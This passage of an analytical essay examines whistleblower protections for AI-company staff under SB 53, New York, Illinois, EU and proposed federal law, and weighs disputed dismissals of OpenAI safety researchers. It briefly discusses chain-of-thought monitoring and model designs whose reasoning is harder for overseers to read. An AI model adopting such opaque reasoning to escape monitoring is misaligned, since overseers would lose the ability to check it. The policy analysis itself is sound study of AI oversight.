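Her better argument is that the company is breaking the law. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Any employee may report a breach. But the release is still two days away and the company has not publicly claimed that the model passed, so there may be no breach to report yet. Her legal position could be stronger after the release, but her warning would be less useful by then.

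Reporting a failure to the chief executive still has a legal effect. SB 53 excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. A chief executive who has read the report would find it hard to use that excuse.

### The anonymous channel and the accused officer

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. According to the statute, as published by FindLaw, the company must tell the person who reported every month how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

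The quarterly rule is useful where directors would otherwise learn about the company only from the chief executive, as OpenAI's old board largely did. It is less useful where the chief executive has enough votes to elect the directors. Neither deadline helps an engineer who has only two days to act.

If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. Read literally, SB 53 still allows the company to share such a report with an accused chief executive. It also does not specify who should investigate, so people who work for the accused may end up doing it. The engineer's report describes an honest mistake and does not accuse an officer, so the chief executive would receive it with the other reports and could probably guess who sent it.

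LawAI also found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, a stricter test. She could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and then have no claim under that section if the company punished her.

SB 53 does not list outside assessors among the people who may receive a report. An engineer who tells an embedded assessor about the script should therefore also tell a manager or the attorney general.

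Those officials may not be able to do much. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law, and the state emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change anything. SB 53 therefore probably does more to lower the chance of retaliation (q in the earlier rule) than to raise the chance that a report changes the outcome (p).

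### Who must prove what

Suppose the company dismisses the engineer a month after her report and blames missed deadlines. Under SB 53 she must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, but it need not be the main one. She might show that her manager knew about the report and had praised her work until then.

The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. It might show that it dismissed others with similar records who had reported nothing. If the evidence on this point is evenly balanced, she wins, but she would lose under a law that kept the burden of proof on her throughout.

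A court can also order temporary relief, such as keeping her in her job, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rules. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This relief could help her more than damages, because she would keep her access to the evidence.

The official fine is too small to deter much. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The main deterrent is a lawsuit, which the employee has to be willing to bring.

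### What New York removed and Illinois added

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a whistleblower section that protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version, which she signed in March 2026, dropped the section. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

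Staff in New York can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which was "extremely narrow" until legislators broadened it, according to Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York’s Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021). Employees now need only reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or endangering the public. LawAI notes that the law also covers contractors, and that significant harm to even one person is enough. On these points, an engineer in New York is better protected than one in San Francisco.

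But the general law does not require an anonymous channel or reports to directors. Employees are normally expected to tell a supervisor before they go to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or a likely cover-up. They also have to prove why the company acted, without the help that SB 53 gives.

Illinois kept whistleblower protections in its frontier AI law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Like California, Illinois requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process.

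### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them properly, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An invalid pathogen test could therefore be a breach whether or not the model is dangerous. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. LawAI thinks SB 53's omission could deter people from reporting in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

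The burden of proof on employees is also lighter than in California. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes the report caused the harm unless the employer can justify what it did. The directive protects some disclosures to the press as well, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, launched an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through the tool. Unlike California's attorney general, the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It would still be unlikely to act within two days.

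The engineer could use the tool from San Francisco, since the AI Act applies to any model that a company offers in Europe. But if her American employer dismissed her and her contract was Californian, a European court probably could not help, so she would have to rely on American law for protection against retaliation.

### Senator Grassley's bill

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

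The words "failed to respond" could matter to the engineer. Two days before the release, the company has arguably not yet failed to respond, because nobody in authority has heard about the script. If she tells her manager in writing and he does nothing, she has a much better basis for going to a regulator or a member of Congress. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could go to a federal court and ask for a jury. She could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay with interest, plus other compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. SB 53 has no similar ban on arbitration, so a California employer may be able to keep a dispute private.

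The Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which Bill Cassidy chairs, has jurisdiction over the bill. Twenty-two groups wrote to him in support of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

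Nearly identical protections could also become law through the annual defence bill, which Congress was still considering in early December. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed them as an amendment in June.

### Whether federal law would override the states

Two House proposals would override parts of state AI law, and neither had become law by early December 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws specifically about AI development for three years. This would affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law most, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's own whistleblower section protected only reports of violations of federal law, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. California staff could have lost their protection for reporting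 dangers that break no law.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, is narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but not generally applicable laws. The summary names SB 53 as a target but does not mention whistleblowers.

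SB 53's ban on retaliation would therefore probably survive, though the anonymous channel is less certain to. But if the transparency duties no longer applied, staff could not report breaches of them. California's general whistleblower law covers violations of federal law, so staff could report breaches of the new federal duties instead.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) could also make staff reports more effective. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, in urgent cases without warning the company first. The largest developers would have to give licensed outside assessors access to their staff and records. The assessors would send their reports to the government and the company at the same time, as Millstone's overseer did. An engineer could then talk to someone who can directly reach an official with the power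 to stop a release, but the summary lists no protection for engineers who do this.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and a possible December floor vote. President Trump had also ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Cooley advises companies that the state laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

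### Whether whistleblower laws work

SB 53 is less than a year old, so the best evidence comes from older laws. Congress strengthened protection for federal employees who report wrongdoing in 1989. In surveys by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the share of witnesses to wrongdoing who said they had reported it rose from about 30 percent in 1983 to about half in 1992. But among those who reported, the share who said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisals also rose, from about a quarter to more than a third. The law may have encouraged people to make riskier reports without making it safer to do so. Other things also changed between the surveys, so it isn't clear that the law caused either rise.

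Employees who sue over retaliation have often lost. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected staff of listed companies who reported fraud, with the same burdens of proof that Grassley's bill would use. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 decisions from the Act's first three years. Employees won 3.6 percent of cases at the first stage and 6.5 percent of appeals. Moberly found officials often misapplied the burden of proof and rejected claims on narrow legal grounds. Some of the claims were presumably weak. The figures also understate how many employees got something, because others received settlements.

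When few claims succeed, even a generous remedy is worth little to an employee before she knows the outcome. If she has a 10 percent chance of winning double her lost pay, she would recover 20 percent of that pay on average. She would need a 50 percent chance for the average to match her lost pay, before counting unvested shares and legal costs.

Rewards have a better record, including outside the health-care frauds described earlier. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared American courts that differed in how favourably they treated whistleblowers who claimed a share of the money recovered. Where courts were more favourable, people filed more lawsuits and a larger share of those lawsuits ended in settlements. The larger share suggests that the money did not mainly attract weak claims, which would be less likely to settle.

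Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers whistleblowers rewards, and adding them would be difficult. A reward is normally a share of the money recovered, and a faulty pathogen test leads to no recovery unless somebody has paid for a false assurance, as could happen if a developer sold the model to the government as safe or misled investors. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are listed companies, so Sarbanes-Oxley already protects their staff when they report a false safety claim that they reasonably believe is defrauding shareholders.

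### Secrets, bad faith and cost

Developers worry that whistleblower laws will expose their trade secrets. American law already gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only when they do so to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who warns of a danger that breaks no law lacks that immunity. A law that protects such warnings should extend the immunity to her, because confidential disclosure to an official poses only a modest risk to the company.

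Some employees who expect to be dismissed surely file reports to make dismissal harder, and a heavy burden of proof on the employer makes this more tempting. But the employee must still have had reasonable grounds for the report, and SB 53 expressly lets companies discipline people for unrelated conduct even while a temporary court order is in force. A manager who documents poor work as it happens faces little risk from such a report. The EU also requires its member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

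SB 53 requires only large developers to run an anonymous channel, and the direct costs are small for companies of that size. The time officials spend on reports they cannot assess is a more serious problem. LawAI wants California's agencies to hire or consult specialists, which seems necessary however many reports they receive.

### When the leader controls the evidence about motive

Employees who sue over retaliation have to show what their managers were thinking, using records that the managers mostly wrote. A chief executive can tell a deputy in person that someone is "not a team player" and leave the deputy to write a critical performance review. A lawsuit can force the company to hand over messages, but not conversations that nobody recorded.

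Legislators have reduced this problem by making motive matter less. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in a Sarbanes-Oxley case against the bank UBS, that an employee need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the decision. Grassley's bill would adopt the same test. The employee still needs evidence that the decision-maker knew or suspected that she had reported something.

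Anonymity makes this harder. If the engineer reports anonymously and the chief executive correctly guesses who she is, she must prove that the guess was made, and the company can truthfully reply that no document identified her. A dated message to a manager exposes her to more risk at first but gives her much better evidence later. She might do best to use her name for a report she expects to have to defend in court, and to stay anonymous when hiding her identity matters more.

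Omissions, such as leaving her off the team for the next model, are even harder to prove, because they could have many plausible reasons. Even after a dismissal, like that of OpenAI's safety executive in January 2026, colleagues may have no way to check the company's reason.

Because the company pays any damages, they may not deter a leader whom nobody can remove. A chief executive who controls the votes can use a settlement as a cheap way to get rid of a critic, and other staff will see that the critic has gone. A regulator could require an independent person to review every proposed dismissal of anyone who has raised a safety concern, much as Millstone's managers did, and to keep the records where the chief executive cannot alter them. None of the American or European laws described here requires this.

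## Judging recent disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic

When a company dismisses a critic, outsiders usually hear two incompatible accounts and see none of the documents. They can still work out which facts the two sides agree on, which facts are disputed, and who holds the evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is a good test case because both sides have said a lot in public.

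### Three researchers and a leak

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied how people can monitor an AI model by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Korbak was also METR's technical contact during its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's programme of safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and a July petition then adopted the term. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition.

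The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Over the summer, staff at AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps, which would make them harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

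On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting confused, and within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Security staff called in several people, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically.

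A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

OpenAI gave them different reasons. According to KJZZ, Korbak wrote that the company cited how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. It told Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Wang says she had once needed this access for work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately.

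On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being The Information's source and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They wrote that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Balesni went further in his own posts and called the dismissals pretextual.

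OpenAI's explanation has grown broader but not much more specific. On 1 October it said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. On 9 October its research leaders said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but the company has not said what that wider breach was. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), they said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once.

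### What both sides accept

| Subject | Accepted by both sides | In dispute | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside safety researchers, partly through Signal | Whether they went beyond what OpenAI had authorised, and whether they shared secrets | The authorisations, internal chat records, and the copy of the proposal that Greenblatt received |
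| The leak | OpenAI investigated one | Whether any of the three had a part in it; they and Greenblatt deny it | The investigators' findings |
| The executive's email | Wang had access to it | How often she used it, and whether by mistake | Access logs, her request to remove the access, and her report of the mistake |
| Motive | All three had openly raised concerns about safety | Whether those concerns contributed to the dismissals | Written reasons, records of the decision, and the treatment of others who did the same things |

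Written reasons would be the easiest evidence for OpenAI to produce. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair justification for not publishing the reasons, but it does not explain why OpenAI would not give them to the three people concerned. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them. Lawyers may well have advised against doing so, since a written reason can become evidence in a lawsuit.

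OpenAI may also have learned from an earlier case to say less about why it dismisses people. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he had also taken security concerns to the board. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which action he was fired for, and this made the company look worse. An employer with a weak case would decide to say less next time, but so would one with a good case that had been through a bad experience with the press.

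The disappearing messages count a little against the researchers. Using them may have been an ordinary precaution, as Korbak says, but it also destroyed the record that could have cleared him and Balesni. An outsider should not conclude from the missing record either that there was a leak or that the chats were harmless.

The most useful figure would be the number of other employees who did the same things and kept their jobs. OpenAI questioned more people than it dismissed, and it could disclose how many of them had discussed work with outsiders on Signal, how many had used disappearing messages, and what happened to them. If ten had done both and OpenAI dismissed only the two best-known critics, that would be strong evidence of a pretext. OpenAI's account would be much more credible if it dismissed everyone who had done both.

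OpenAI seems to have handled information fairly loosely. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports former employees as saying that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. At such a company, investigators will find some breach by almost anyone they examine closely, so bias can enter when they choose whom to examine. OpenAI had an innocent reason to examine Korbak and Balesni, because both were in touch with the man it suspected. It has offered no similar explanation for examining Wang.

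The company also had a real security problem. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Nobody has linked him to the three. But a company that starts to enforce neglected rules will seem to be retaliating against the first people it catches, even if it isn't.

The timing of the dismissals is weak evidence of retaliation. The three raised concerns so often that almost any dismissal date would have fallen soon after one of their warnings. Korbak had even written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI also did not dismiss the other signatories of the July petition en masse, so calling for a slowdown is evidently not enough to get someone dismissed. The three worked unusually closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI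 says that some of this work broke its rules, and the researchers say the rules are an excuse, so this difference is consistent with both accounts.

An independent reviewer could settle much of this by reading the investigators' file and interviewing everyone the investigators questioned. The safety committee of OpenAI's board, which received the letter, could commission such a review. The reviewer would have to publish more than a summary for outsiders to be able to judge the findings, which they could not do with WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal.

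Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence whether the researchers' concerns contributed to their dismissal, which is all an employee has to show under the newer whistleblower laws. It is reasonable to count the lack of written reasons against OpenAI, since it could give them to the three at any time. Balesni himself has allowed for an innocent explanation, saying in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

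### What has happened since October

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and individual members of Congress cannot compel one.

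Their letter also describes a more ordinary case of staff reporting a failure. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the lawmakers' leader.

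If that account is right, at least some OpenAI staff noticed an important weakness and reported it to people who could have fixed it. Nobody seems to have punished the two employees. The problem would therefore be futility, and a promise not to retaliate would have made no difference.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The three researchers had feared that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to keep such assessors away. But the agreements give assessors much less access than the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that none of them can read the company's internal chat, and only two seem to have permission to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't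 be enough*, 2026).

Apollo's terms matter most to someone with a failure to report. If an employee approaches Apollo's staff without being on OpenAI's list of people approved in advance, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The engineer with the faulty grading script could therefore tell Apollo about it in confidence only if she was on that list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but such a request would identify her.

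Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a useful exception that allows Apollo to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. Assessors could confirm a fault such as a broken script for themselves, if the agreement let them see it.

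By early December OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not giving its assessors the promised access and had treated the assessment as covering only one part of a model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's initial offer, that Apollo could see records from the company's largest training run of its kind, and that it could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. A list of the requests and answers would settle much of the dispute.

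### Why colleagues may fall silent whoever is right

Staff at OpenAI have to decide whether to report the next failure without knowing why the company dismissed their three colleagues. Under the earlier rule, a colleague with the engineer's figures for an accountable leader reports if

0.4 × 100 > q × 150 + 5

which means that she stops once she puts the chance of retaliation, q, above 23 percent (35/150).

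She can reach that figure while thinking that OpenAI is probably telling the truth. Suppose she would put q at 10 percent if the three had mishandled secrets, and at 40 percent if the company had punished them for their concerns. She then stops reporting once she thinks the chance that it punished them for this reason is above 44 percent (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.23). She would therefore stay quiet even if she were 55 percent confident in OpenAI's account.

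An employee who has complete confidence in the company might still hesitate to take a concern to an assessor. If she believes that the three researchers broke a rule but can't tell which one, she may worry about breaking it herself. Losing her job for that would hurt her as much as retaliation would. Clear rules about what staff may tell outsiders would help, and the three researchers asked for them. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly provides such rules. The company said its staff should share information with METR, except for listed categories such as the designs of its models.

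Staff are likely to stop reporting minor concerns before major ones. If the same employee values the outcome at 50 instead of 100, she stops reporting once q exceeds 10 percent. Many early warnings are minor concerns, such as an odd test result that may not matter. A leader who still hears about the occasional serious problem might not notice that the early warnings have stopped.

There is little evidence that reporting has changed. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he is also a party to the dispute and was repeating what others had told him. Wang said she feared that staff would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was really going on, which is a prediction. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many concerns OpenAI's staff raised before and after 1 October,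 so there is no public measure of any chilling effect.

OpenAI could produce those figures by counting the safety concerns that staff raised in the months before and after the dismissals, sorted by subject and seriousness, and counting staff contacts with outside safety groups over the same periods. The comparison would be imperfect, because the break-in, the congressional questions and the arrival of assessors also affected what people wanted to report. But a fall as large as the one among Dutch air traffic controllers, whose reports halved after a prosecution, would be hard to miss.

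### The executive OpenAI dismissed in January

OpenAI gave a much more specific reason when it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026 after a leave of absence. It said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. Beiermeister had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, known as "adult mode". According to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a statement from the campaign group Demand Progress, she warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

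A specific reason is easier to check than a vague one. A reviewer could ask whether the male employee complained before Beiermeister objected to adult mode, who investigated, and what OpenAI did in similar cases. The company's account would be more credible if the complaint came first, though managers can also use a genuine complaint to dismiss someone they already wanted to remove. It would be much less credible if somebody went looking for a complaint after she objected. None of this evidence is public, so outsiders can't judge this reason any better than the vague one from October.

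Giving a specific reason may also have done more damage than giving none. Beiermeister has to defend herself against an accusation of discrimination whenever she discusses child safety, whereas Korbak, Balesni and Wang can say that nobody has told them what they did. Staff who hear no reason are left guessing, but a damaging reason may teach them that they can lose their reputation by speaking up, whether or not the accusation is true.

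Her warning was closer to a failure report than most of what the three researchers said publicly, because it concerned specific safeguards on one product. OpenAI could show that it took the warning seriously by publishing who examined those safeguards after she left and what they found. That would not settle why it dismissed her, but her colleagues would learn whether her report had achieved anything.

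Within about nine months, OpenAI dismissed four people who had worked on safety. It had dismissed Aschenbrenner earlier, and each of the five denied or disputed the company's account. These cases should make an outsider somewhat more suspicious. But a large company dismisses many people, some of them for good reason, and journalists rarely write about a dismissed safety employee who has no dispute with the company. A fair comparison would need the dismissal rates of staff who had raised serious concerns and of similar staff who had not.

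### What Jacob Coxon's resignation shows about Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which had shocked him. He warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, and the warning went viral. Some Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of it. A colleague wrote in a staff chat that they had all been saying this, and evidently did not think it was dangerous to write. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that same month.

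This is reasonably good evidence that Anthropic's staff can voice fears about AI in general without much risk. The people who agreed with Coxon are better evidence than Coxon, because he spoke as he left and the company could no longer fire him. It would be worth checking in a year whether those who agreed with him have kept their roles and access to important work.

Staff who voice general fears about AI may still not report a specific failure. A researcher who says that AI might kill everyone is not accusing a colleague of a mistake or delaying next week's release, and needs no confidential evidence. At Anthropic, the researcher would also be agreeing with much of what the chief executive says in public. An engineer who reports that a safety test was invalid embarrasses the manager who approved it, holds up a launch, and may have to discuss confidential results to be believed.

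OpenAI shows that staff can be free to discuss AI's dangers in public and still struggle to get leaders to act on a specific problem. While employed there, Balesni could write publicly that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans, and hundreds of his colleagues could sign a petition asking their industry to slow down. Yet when two employees reportedly gave executives a specific warning about monitoring, they were told there was no time. An assessor who judged OpenAI's culture by its staff's social media posts would have rightly thought it unusually open about AI risk in general, but would not have seen how executives responded to internal warnings.

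A lack of public criticism can also mislead, because staff may be frightened or the company may deal with concerns so well that nobody needs to speak publicly. An assessor should therefore ask what happened to any specific reports that public critics first made inside the company. Coxon's warning was about the direction of the whole industry, so it doesn't show what happened to such reports at Anthropic.

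### Whether these cases are typical

AIWI has published the largest easy-to-use collection of comparable cases. It found more than 70 cases of whistleblowing at AI and technology companies and, by March 2026, had written up 22 that concerned AI safety or the frontier developers. Six of the 22 involve named people, and the other 16 are summaries of anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026.

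Some patterns in the collection fit the disputes described here. In four of the six named cases, people reported internally first and went outside later, and Korbak, Balesni and Beiermeister also raised their concerns internally. According to one of the anonymous summaries, OpenAI built a tool that used internal chat and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information. That fits the company's behaviour in September, though any company with valuable secrets would want something similar.

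Outcomes for people who speak up vary more than recent headlines suggest. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. Microsoft changed the product, and he still works there. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, has won two legal cases. Several others have founded non-profit organisations or continued to work in the field. Speaking up therefore does not always lead to dismissal, even for people who go public under their own names.

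AIWI reports that all six named cases had some impact on the company, but this figure is almost no help in predicting what a new report would achieve. AIWI counts public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, and any case famous enough to include has almost certainly attracted some. AIWI also asked the whistleblowers to comment on drafts but did not contact the companies, so the summaries lean towards the whistleblowers' accounts.

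The bigger problem is that a collection of public disputes omits failures that nobody reported, failures that managers quietly fixed, and reports that employees gave up on after the first refusal. Suppose staff at each of two companies notice 100 serious failures. At the first, they report 80, managers fix 78, and the two employees whom managers ignored go to the press. At the second, frightened staff report only 10, managers fix none, and one employee goes to the press. The collection would include two cases from the first company and one from the second, although the first has a much healthier culture.

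This makes it risky to rank companies by how often they appear. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, which may reflect worse conduct, more press attention or staff who are more willing to talk. None of the cases involve Google DeepMind. Its staff may have had no serious failures to disclose in those twelve months, reported failures successfully inside the company, or kept quiet. The collection is useful for learning how companies respond to staff who speak up, but it can't show which of these explanations is correct.
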